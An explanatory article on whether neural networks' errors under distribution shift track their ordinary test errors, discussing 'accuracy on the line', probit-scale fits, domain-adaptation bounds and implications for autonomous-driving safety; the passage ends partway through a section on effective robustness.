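# Whether neural networks' out-of-distribution errors track their in-distribution errors

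## What does it mean for errors under unfamiliar conditions to track ordinary errors?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers. A developer runs it on examples and gradually changes the numbers until its outputs fit the supplied answers. For a network that recognises objects, each example is an image with a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The developer adjusts the network using some of the examples, called the training data, and holds back others as test data. The error rate is the share of test examples the network gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right.

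Test data of this sort are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions. A distribution is the set of probabilities with which different images and labels occur. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small ID test error shows only that a network will perform well on new samples from exactly the same distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or in different proportions. The difference between the training data and the data a network later receives is called a distribution shift.

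Even a modest shift in conditions can raise a network's error rate substantially. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to name the animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19.06% of new photographs from the cameras used for training and 41.04% of photographs from other cameras in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar and only the surroundings were new.

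### Kinds of shift

Fog makes an image of a pedestrian paler and reduces its contrast, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this covariate shift. The probability of an input x, p(x), changes, while the probability of a label y given that input, p(y|x), stays the same. Their examples include a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, and a camera that starts to produce blurred pictures.

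The proportions of different groups in the data can change even if each group looks the same. Suppose cyclists make up one road user in 200 in the suburb where a company collected its data, and one in ten in the city centre where it now operates. If the network misses 10% of cyclists and 1% of other road users in both places, its overall miss rate rises from about 1.05% in the suburb to 1.9% in the city. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this label shift, in which p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. When the groups are subdivisions of a label, such as cyclists at night, the usual term is subpopulation shift.

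A shift can also break the link between a feature (a property of the image) and the label. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom. On a two-lane road, headlights coming from the left belong to normal traffic in the United States but to a vehicle on the wrong side of the road in the United Kingdom. The imported car also encounters different weather, vehicles and road layouts, so in practice several kinds of shift occur together.

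### Spurious correlation

Broken links do the most damage when a network has learned the wrong feature. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the standard example of a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. A network that relies mostly on the background will do well in training and just as well on the ID test, because the test cows also stand on grass. Its accuracy will collapse on cows in a desert. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning one that helps on ID data and fails elsewhere. Beery and colleagues give a real example, in which a commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99 but left "cow" out of its top five labels for a cow on a beach.

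Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier can rely on an image's background even when the object's shape is enough to identify it. They split handwritten digits into two classes and added an artificial "background colour" that matched the class in most training images but in no test images. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes perfectly, yet the stronger the link between colour and class in training, the less accurate their linear classifier was in testing.

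Here the probability of "cow" given the background has changed, which *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) calls correlation shift. Strictly, p(y|x) has not changed, since a cow on sand is still a cow. Correlation shift can arise in many ways in driving data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports experiments with buses and trucks in which detectors could rely too heavily on colour or background. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes how a network may use a nearby stroller as a shortcut to "pedestrian", or learn to slow down simply because it is at an intersection, since the traffic in its training data mostly braked there.

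### The driving stack, and the shortage of severe errors

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into driving. In the older modular design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) traces over two decades, perception locates and labels objects, prediction forecasts how other road users will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. End-to-end designs train these steps together, sometimes as a single network. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects, with a separate layer that checks each path the model generates. Because other steps come between perception and driving, a perception error does not necessarily cause a crash. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End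 Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that the scores which perception modules optimise may be only weakly related to planning. Failing to detect a pedestrian ahead may be fatal, for example, while missing a parked car three lanes away has no effect on the drive.

Ordinary perception errors are easy to count. A detector that misses 1% of 100,000 labelled pedestrians produces 1,000 misses to study. Severe outcomes are rare, even among human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), using US government figures, gives rates of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes crashes roughly 150 times as common as deaths.

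Waymo's record shows a similar pattern. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies that about 185 did happen. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three. If the company's human benchmark is fair, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between three crashes and an expected 58 or so. But three crashes are too few to show whether the latest software halved the rate or doubled it, let alone how often a misperception was to blame. Data from a single city provide even less evidence. In Atlanta, according to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the same miles. Waymo's cars had none, but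 a driver exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would also have none about 30% of the time.

Ordinary errors are plentiful and errors under unfamiliar conditions are scarce, so it would be convenient to use the first in place of the second. Whether that is justified depends on what it means for errors under unfamiliar conditions to track ordinary ones.

### Three meanings of "track"

One meaning is that models with better in-distribution scores also have better out-of-distribution scores. If this holds, a developer choosing between two networks can pick the one with the better in-distribution score.

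A much stronger claim is that a single model's OOD error rate can be calculated from its ID error rate. Some people make the same claim about tail errors, which are errors on inputs so rare that they hardly affect the average. Anyone who uses ordinary test results to promise a limit on dangerous misperceptions per million miles needs this claim to be true, because a ranking of models doesn't predict their error rates.

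The remaining meaning is that errors on ordinary and unfamiliar data have the same causes. If so, engineers who fix a network's errors on ordinary data will also be fixing its errors on unfamiliar data.

It is easy to slide from the ranking to the other two claims, and an invented example shows why one shouldn't. Suppose a company has built three pedestrian detectors, A, B and C, each on more training data than the last. These are the percentages of pedestrians they miss:

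| Detector | Ordinary daytime streets | Fog | People carrying mattresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 2% | 14% | 50% |
| C | 1% | 11% | 45% |

C beats B and B beats A in every column, so the ranking in ordinary conditions holds in all the others. But C's 1% miss rate in ordinary conditions isn't enough to work out its 11% in fog or 45% with mattresses. Applying an older model's multiplier doesn't help either, because A misses five times as many pedestrians in fog as in ordinary conditions, while C misses eleven times as many.

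C's rates on the unfamiliar images can be found without testing C on them. A straight line through the results for A and B in fog gives exactly 11% for C, and the same method works for mattresses. But each line requires labelled images of that condition, so the method can't be used for a hazard that nobody has thought to photograph.

C's misses have different causes under different conditions. Nearly all of its ordinary misses are distant pedestrians only a few pixels tall. In fog, it misses people because contrast is low. The people carrying mattresses are close and fill much of the picture, but C finds people mainly by their heads and shoulders, and the mattress hides both. A sharper camera would remove most of the ordinary misses but would not help C detect the people carrying mattresses. The ranking held anyway because more data of every sort reduced all these errors somewhat, even though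 their causes differ.

The mattress carriers also show why tail errors are hard to find in an average. If one pedestrian in 100,000 carries a mattress, C's misses on mattress carriers add 0.00045 percentage points to its overall miss rate. If C missed all of them, they would add 0.001 percentage points. No ordinary test set of realistic size could reveal the difference.

These people walk the same streets where the training data was collected, so a rare input is not always OOD in the strict sense. The training set may just contain too few examples like it. Hodge and colleagues make a similar distinction with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them, though the network may fail to learn it from the few training images that show it.

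### What the classical bound allows

Learning theory does offer a general guarantee that connects the two error rates. Call the ID distribution D and the OOD distribution D′, and write acc for the accuracy of a model f on each. In the form that Miller and colleagues give, the guarantee is:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d is a distance between the distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under D and its probability under D′. "The model labels this example correctly" is an event, and its probabilities under D and D′ are the two accuracies, so the accuracies can differ by at most the total variation distance.

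The bound is informative when the distance between the distributions is small. A model with 99% ID accuracy and a distance of 0.02 must have at least 97% accuracy on the OOD data. With a distance of 0.9, the same model could have an OOD accuracy anywhere from 9% to 100%, and a model with 95% ID accuracy could have one anywhere from 5% to 100%. The bound therefore does not guarantee that the model with higher ID accuracy will also have higher OOD accuracy.

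Distances between image distributions are usually large. If a simple program can separate foggy pictures from clear ones almost without error, then the event "this picture is foggy" has probability near 0 under one distribution and near 1 under the other. The distance is therefore close to 1, and the bound excludes almost nothing. The distance reflects every difference between the two sets of images, including those that don't affect the model's errors.

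Theorists have known this for a long time. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, state a version for error rates, in which OOD error is at most ID error plus a divergence (twice the total variation distance) plus a term for any difference in how the two domains assign labels. They then complain about their own divergence: finite samples do not allow an accurate estimate of it in general, and it inflates the bound unnecessarily. Their replacement considers only inputs on which two classifiers from a chosen family disagree. Roughly, one estimates it by training a classifier to tell ID inputs from OOD inputs, and the worse that classifier does, the closer the domains. The new bound, leaving aside a term for sampling error, is:

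OOD error ≤ ID error + ½ × (new divergence) + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on both domains. It cannot be dropped because, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, even zero divergence between the inputs may not be enough. Identical images can carry different labels in the two domains. Measuring λ requires labelled OOD data, which a developer facing an unfamiliar hazard lacks. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) keeps the same basic form, bounding OOD error by ID error plus a measure of shift, while allowing for noisy labels.

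Even a better measure of the distance between two sets of conditions would not measure the error gap between them. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares road tests of the same driving system in the same region in different weeks. A classifier could tell the weeks apart with 53.4% accuracy, slightly better than chance. The paper cautions that a detectable shift in driving scenarios does not necessarily change every performance measure by a similar amount.

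An upper limit of this kind allows almost any pattern beneath it, including none. Miller and colleagues found a much more orderly pattern on many image datasets. When they plotted OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, very different models fell close to a single rising line.

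## Do models that do better on ordinary data also do better on shifted data?

Researchers found the rising line while studying a different problem, overfitting to test sets. For about ten years, people working on image recognition had compared their networks on the same few test sets, often adjusting a network's settings until its score improved. This tuning can fit a network to the quirks of those test images, so that its score overstates its accuracy on fresh images of the same kind.

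Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, checked for this by building a new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". Accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new set across a broad range of networks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported results for both datasets.

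### The remade test sets

The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same source, matched the keywords behind each class, and had two graduate students do the labelling that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the website Flickr at around the same time as the originals, hired online workers to check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. They then tested networks spanning a decade, plus a few older methods.

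Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the models finished in nearly the same order as before, and on a graph of new accuracy against original accuracy they lay close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

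A slope above 1 means that models gained more than a point on the new test set for each point they gained on the old one. If the later networks had improved because they were tuned on the old images, their gains would have been smaller on new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore thought overfitting an unlikely cause of the drop, though they could not exclude overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points.

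They also read the slopes as good news about robustness, since better models lost fewer points. Counting errors gives a less flattering picture. Here are five of their CIFAR-10 models, with the last column worked out from their figures:

| Model | Error, original images | Error, new images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (not a deep network) | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| Cuda-convnet | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
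| ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |

The best network makes the fewest errors on both ordinary and shifted data, but its error rate also rises by the largest proportion between the two, as it did for the best of the invented pedestrian detectors in fog.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder because of small differences in how people had chosen them. For each candidate photograph, they knew what share of workers had picked it as a member of a named class. They used this share to assemble three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average on the set that matched the originals most closely, where the average share was 73%. It fell by 3.2 points on a set with an average share of 85%, and rose by 2.1 points on the photographs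 that workers had picked most often.

The models lay close to a line on all three sets, even though a detail of the selection procedure moved their average accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the range covered by the convolutional networks (the standard design for images) that came after AlexNet, an early one. Original accuracy predicted which models would do better on the new photographs, but not whether their average accuracy would rise by 2 points or fall by 12.

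"Harder" here means harder for the models. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, Recht and colleagues found no significant drop in average human accuracy on the new pictures that were hardest for the models.

### Three thousand models

A remade test set is about as mild a shift as anyone could devise. Miller and colleagues looked for the line under larger ones, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations. For each pair of datasets they followed three steps:

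1. Train many models on samples from the first dataset, varying the design, the amount of data, the random starting point and the training algorithm.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the first dataset and on images from the second.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy along one axis and OOD accuracy along the other.

The models ranged from modern networks to much older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which labels an image by copying the labels of the most similar training images. To measure how tightly the points followed a line, Miller and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line. These are some of the results, all after a stretching of the axes that the next part explains:

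| Training data | What changes in the OOD test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht's remade set (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures from a different source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial change of brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | Recht's remade set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered household objects) | Lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
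| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | New wildlife cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New wildlife cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result is the most impressive of these because the shift comes from a real application and the score is demanding. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. Each model's OOD score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

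The wildlife cameras pose the same problem that Beery and colleagues studied. The line fits much less closely here. It accounts for 88% of the variation among networks first trained on ImageNet ("pretrained" networks), but little more than half among those trained only on the wildlife photographs. The two groups also follow different lines. A biologist choosing between two networks trained from scratch would have some reason, but not a strong one, to prefer the network with the better score on ordinary data.

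Miller and colleagues then varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10 and a second remake of it. They changed the size of the models and the settings of the training algorithm, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on random samples of 1% to 80% of that data. Each change moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99 every time. A half-trained network and a fully trained one with less data had about the same OOD accuracy if they had the same ID accuracy. So more data from the same source improves accuracy under shift, but only by as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy would suggest.

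Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work that found similar trends in object detection, language processing and magnetic resonance imaging. The claim that better models are better everywhere comes from these results, but Miller and colleagues also reported its first exceptions, including tissue slides from a new hospital. More recently, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line can be an artifact of pooling dissimilar examples, so a tight line is no longer good evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare.

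### The probit scale

Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages has to fail somewhere. For a model that guesses among the ten CIFAR-10 classes and is right 10% of the time, Recht's formula predicts an accuracy of −56% on the new pictures.

The probit scale removes these limits. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is the z at which Φ(z) equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, 97.7% has a probit of 2, and 99.87% has a probit of 3. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where small differences in accuracy are proportionally large differences in the number of errors.

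The CIFAR-10 models in the first table show why the probit scale helps. The line in plain percentages predicts 93.6% for the best network on the new pictures, but it scored 95.5%. On the probit scale, a line through only the best and worst of the five models predicts the other three to within half a percentage point. That line has a slope of almost exactly 1 and an offset of −0.45. The slope of 1.69, which made later networks seem to be getting more robust, came from measuring in plain percentages.

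*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares linear fits for the ImageNet models in plain percentages and on the probit scale. In percentages, R² is 0.988, but one model lies 4.4 points from the line. On the probit scale, R² is 0.998 and the largest miss is 1 point. A high R² is easy to get here because the models range from 21% to 83% accuracy, and almost any prediction error is small compared with that spread.

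Even a perfect line does not make OOD errors proportional to ID errors. Simple arithmetic with an invented line shows this. Suppose the line has slope 0.7 on the probit scale and passes through the origin, so that OOD probit = 0.7 × ID probit. A model with 1% ID error has 99% accuracy and a probit of 2.326. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.628, which corresponds to an accuracy of 94.8% and an error of 5.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and sets beside it a line with slope 1 and offset −0.45, like the one for CIFAR-10:

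| ID error | OOD error, slope 0.7 | Ratio to ID error | OOD error, slope 1, offset −0.45 | Ratio to ID error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.9 | 20.3% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.2 | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 | 0.41% | 4.1 |

On the line with slope 0.7, a hundredfold cut in errors on ordinary data reduces OOD errors only about twelvefold, so the ratio of OOD errors to ordinary errors rises from about 2 to about 15. Someone who found that a model made twice as many errors in fog, and assumed that ratio would hold as the model improved, would underestimate the improved model's errors in fog by a factor of more than seven.

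The two lines also show the danger of extending a fit beyond the data. They differ by less than 2 points where ID error is 10%, but almost fourfold where it is 0.1%. Someone whose models all had error rates near 10% could hardly tell which line they were on, and would have no basis for a forecast at 0.1%. Measuring very low error rates directly takes large test sets, because a network with a true error rate of 0.1% would make about two errors on the 2,000 pictures of the remade CIFAR-10.

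Extrapolating a fitted line can give absurd predictions. A probit line with slope 1.1 and offset −0.3 seems reasonable for ordinary models, but above an ID accuracy of 99.87% it predicts higher accuracy under shift than without it. The slope can also change between weaker and stronger models. Mania and Sra mention that on ImageNet-A, a variant of ImageNet, two straight pieces with different slopes describe the models fairly well, so a line fitted only to the weaker models would give wrong predictions for the stronger ones.

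Miller and colleagues make a testable conjecture that, for models trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a probit line predicts accuracy on the remade set to within 1 percentage point. They make similar conjectures for ImageNet and the satellite images. Such a regularity would be remarkable, but it would be too imprecise to predict rare errors, since 1 point is twice the total error rate of a network that is wrong 0.5% of the time.

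### Why there might be a line

Models don't have to fall on a line mathematically. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a good network's answers with random guesses produces a model above the probit line, even though it is worse than the original on both datasets. So the explanation for the trend has to come from the models people train and the shifts they encounter in practice.

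Recht and colleagues offered a simple account, with a warning not to take it for the true one. Give every image a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and let the model label the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on that set works out as

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of the accuracy is then (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which rises linearly with skill s. The same is true on a second test set with its own mean and variance. Eliminating s gives a straight line between the two probits, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and offset (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and the offset is negative, which is what the CIFAR-10 figures look like.

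The account assumes that a single number can describe a model's skill, which means the same images must be hard for all models. A single number can't describe a detector that works very well in daylight but very badly in fog, or one that recognises people by their heads and shoulders. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) provides some evidence for a shared scale of difficulty. It uses trained models to score how confusing each image is. OOD datasets had higher average scores than the ID test set, and grouping images by score made it possible to predict the OOD accuracies of a range of models without OOD labels. But the paper attributes part of the confusion to spurious correlations, such as a sea background that networks associate with ships, so an image may be hard for all the networks because they learned the same shortcut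 from the same training data.

#### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues derived a line without any notion of difficulty. In their model there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. The ID examples of each class form a round cloud, a Gaussian distribution, centred on yμ and with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift changes the centres and the spread:

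μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α scales the original separation between the classes, γ scales the spread, and βΔ moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. Each classifier is linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers by a weight from the list θ, adds the results, and chooses a class by the sign of the total.

For such a classifier, the probit of ID accuracy is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the classifier's dividing boundary, measured in units of σ. After the shift, the probit equals α/γ times its old value plus a leftover term. The leftover is β/(γσ) times the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the cosine is close to 0. Theorem 1 of the paper makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

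|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

The classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope α/γ, and the most they can deviate from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a simulation, Miller and colleagues used α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and 100,000 dimensions, which gives the same slope of 0.7 as the worked example above. If σ is 1 and δ is 5%, the deviation is at most 0.0043 on the probit scale, too small to see on a graph. With 100 dimensions, it could reach 0.14, or roughly 4 percentage points of OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy.

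The theorem requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If an opponent who knows θ chooses Δ to point in the opposite direction, the cosine between them is −1 regardless of the number of dimensions. With the same values of α, β, γ and σ, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy then drops to about 65% on the shifted data, whereas the line predicts about 82%.

The assumption can fail even without an adversary. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them has weights that point partly in the direction of "grass", and moving from pasture to beach changes the data along that direction. Of two networks with the same ID accuracy, one may rely on grass more and so lose more accuracy on the beach. The theorem fits shifts that are unrelated to what the models learned, so it doesn't cover shifts that affect learned shortcuts.

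#### A test with noise

The round clouds are also an assumption, and Miller and colleagues could test this one. A dataset's covariance describes how its numbers vary, both individually and together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so photographs vary a lot in broad patches of light and dark and much less in fine detail. Isotropic noise, which looks like the static on an old television, has the same strength in every direction, so adding it to photographs changes the shape of the cloud.

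A made-up example shows why the shape of the noise matters. Classifier A relies on a feature with a signal of 4 and a spread of 2, and classifier B relies on one with a signal of 1 and a spread of 0.5. Both have an ID accuracy of 97.7%, or a probit of 2. Adding isotropic noise with a spread of 1 lowers A's accuracy only to 96.3%, but B's to 81.4%. If the noise instead has the same covariance as the data, it doubles the variance of both features, and both classifiers fall to 92.1%. Equal ID accuracy leads to equal OOD accuracy only in the second case.

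Miller and colleagues compared models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they added isotropic noise to the test images, in-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy poorly (R² = 0.44). R² rose to 0.93 for the same models when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

This is a success for such a simple theory, which was about linear classifiers and two round clouds of data but also applied to neural networks and photographs. However, the evidence comes from a single dataset and a single kind of corruption. Miller and colleagues say that an ideal theory would explain why artificial fog gives a precise line and plain noise does not, and that theirs does not fully do so. They also found that every corruption gave a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and left open why.

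#### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra drop the assumptions of Gaussian data and linear classifiers. They begin with the observation that, among real networks, the stronger ones get right nearly everything the weaker ones get right. If a model with 70% accuracy and one with 80% made their errors independently, the weaker would be right and the stronger wrong on 14% of images (0.7 × 0.2). Mania and Sra computed this share for every pair among 66 ImageNet models. It was always below 9%, and below 5% for 76% of the pairs.

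To see how this produces a line, take three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and suppose that each is right on every image that the weaker models get right. Then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on a further 10%, and none on the remaining 20%. A shift changes the sizes of these four groups. If the two groups of 10% grow or shrink by similar proportions, the middle model's accuracy stays about halfway between the other two, and the three models stay close to a line.

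So the second condition is that the shift must not change the size of such groups too much. Between ImageNet and its remake, Mania and Sra found that a group's share fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, give or take less than one percentage point. Within those limits, the middle model in the example can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two.

Mania and Sra show with invented cases that neither condition is enough alone. If the three models are perfectly nested but the shift is unrestricted, their accuracies can become 50%, 90% and 90%. If the shift is as mild as the one between ImageNet and its remake but the models err independently, the accuracies can become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which makes the second model clearly worse than the first even though it was better on ordinary data.

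The argument explains why there should be a rough line, but it doesn't explain most of the line's precision. When Mania and Sra allow the models to be imperfectly nested, as real ones are, the middle model can be up to 8.4 points from the line through the other two, whereas the real ImageNet models all lie within 1 point of their probit line. They also don't know why networks make such similar mistakes, and ask whether the cause is the training data, the type of model or something else. Checking the second condition requires labelled images from both datasets, so it can't be used to confirm in advance that the line will hold under a given shift.

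Rare hazards are the most likely to violate that condition. Suppose only the newest of several detectors finds people carrying mattresses. These people make up one in 100,000 pedestrians in the suburb where the company tested its cars, but one in ten outside a furniture warehouse. The share of images that only the newest detector gets right therefore rises from almost zero to a tenth, and we can no longer use the older detectors' accuracies in the suburb to predict their accuracies outside the warehouse with any certainty.

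Later theory has produced lines in other simplified settings. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) proves the result for random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer of a network and leaves the rest at random values. The proof applies when these models have more adjustable numbers than the training data can determine. In this setting the slope is never negative, so a model that improves on ordinary data never gets worse on shifted data. The theory also implies that an ID improvement brings a relatively larger OOD improvement when the shift is to harder data, and a relatively smaller one when the shift is to easier data. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) extends this theory to how often pairs of models agree.

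The guarantee about the slope holds only for these idealised models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows in theory and by experiment that mislabelled training examples, combined with irrelevant features, can make the slope negative.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models behind the original finding were image classifiers from 2021 or earlier. There is less evidence about the larger models that have since become standard, and it is less direct.

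*OODBench* (2026) tests ten leading vision-language models, which answer questions about images. All ten scored significantly lower on the harder of its two OOD sets than on ordinary images. One open-source model was right on 85.2% of the ordinary examples but only 47.9% of one OOD set, where guessing would give 50%. The paper argues that larger models will not remove the problem, because what makes the data OOD does not depend on the size of the model. These low scores do not refute accuracy on the line, which is about whether the models that do better on ordinary images also do better on OOD images, however low their OOD scores are.

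When models have nearly equal ID scores, it is often hard to predict which will do better on shifted data. In Recht and colleagues' study, the networks that ranked first and fourth on ImageNet scored 82.9% and 82.5%. On the new photographs both scored 72.2%, and they ranked third and first, respectively. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports larger differences. It scores eight vision-language models on how well each step of their reasoning matches what is visible. Among pairs of models within 1% of each other in ID accuracy, the one with better grounding lost 4% to 7% less accuracy under shift. Eight models are too few to establish a general rule, and the 24 data points behind the main correlation come from measuring those same eight models on three benchmarks. Still, the result gives a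 developer with two equally accurate models a reason to compare them on more than accuracy.

The largest study on language models is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who were inspired by the work on images. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Instead of accuracy they measured loss, a number that is high when a model gives the correct text a low probability. And they had no matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets, so they compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to standard test questions. The two followed a smooth curve:

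test loss ≈ K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model can reach on each kind of data, and K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. Changing the model's size, the training algorithm's settings or the length of text the model processed at once had a negligible effect on the curve. Changing the architecture also had little effect. Mamba models, which process text quite differently from the transformers behind most chatbots, fell on nearly the same curves as Llama transformers trained on the same text.

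A smooth curve in loss is limited evidence about errors. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a Mamba model's loss followed the curve well, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small, with about 420 million parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest systems.

Only the training text moved the curve substantially. Two Mamba models of the same size, trained on different collections of web pages, had almost the same average loss on general text (3.63 and 3.61), but their average losses on the test questions were 3.88 and 4.75. The model with the lower test loss had trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About two-thirds of the gap in test loss came from MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects.

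## Can pretraining or broader data make a model more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts?

If all of a developer's models lie on one line, the developer can raise out-of-distribution accuracy only by raising in-distribution accuracy by the matching amount. A model above the line has higher out-of-distribution accuracy than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, called a model's height above the line its effective robustness, and much of the research since has looked for ways to increase it.

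### Effective robustness

For a model f, the definition is

effective robustness(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line through standard models predicts for a model with ID accuracy x.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give a fitted line for ImageNet and its remake, ImageNet-V2. They use the logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 100% much as the probit does:

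logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 × logit(x) − 0.4896

Take an invented model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet. Its logit is 1.099, the line turns this into 0.524, and converting back gives a predicted accuracy of 62.8% on the new photographs. If the model actually scores 66%, its effective robustness is 3.2 percentage points. Here it is (as B) beside two invented models that lie exactly on the line:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Gap | Predicted | Effective robustness |
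|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 62.8% | 12.2 | 62.8% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 66.0% | 9.0 | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| C | 95% | 90.3% | 4.7 | 90.3% | 0 |

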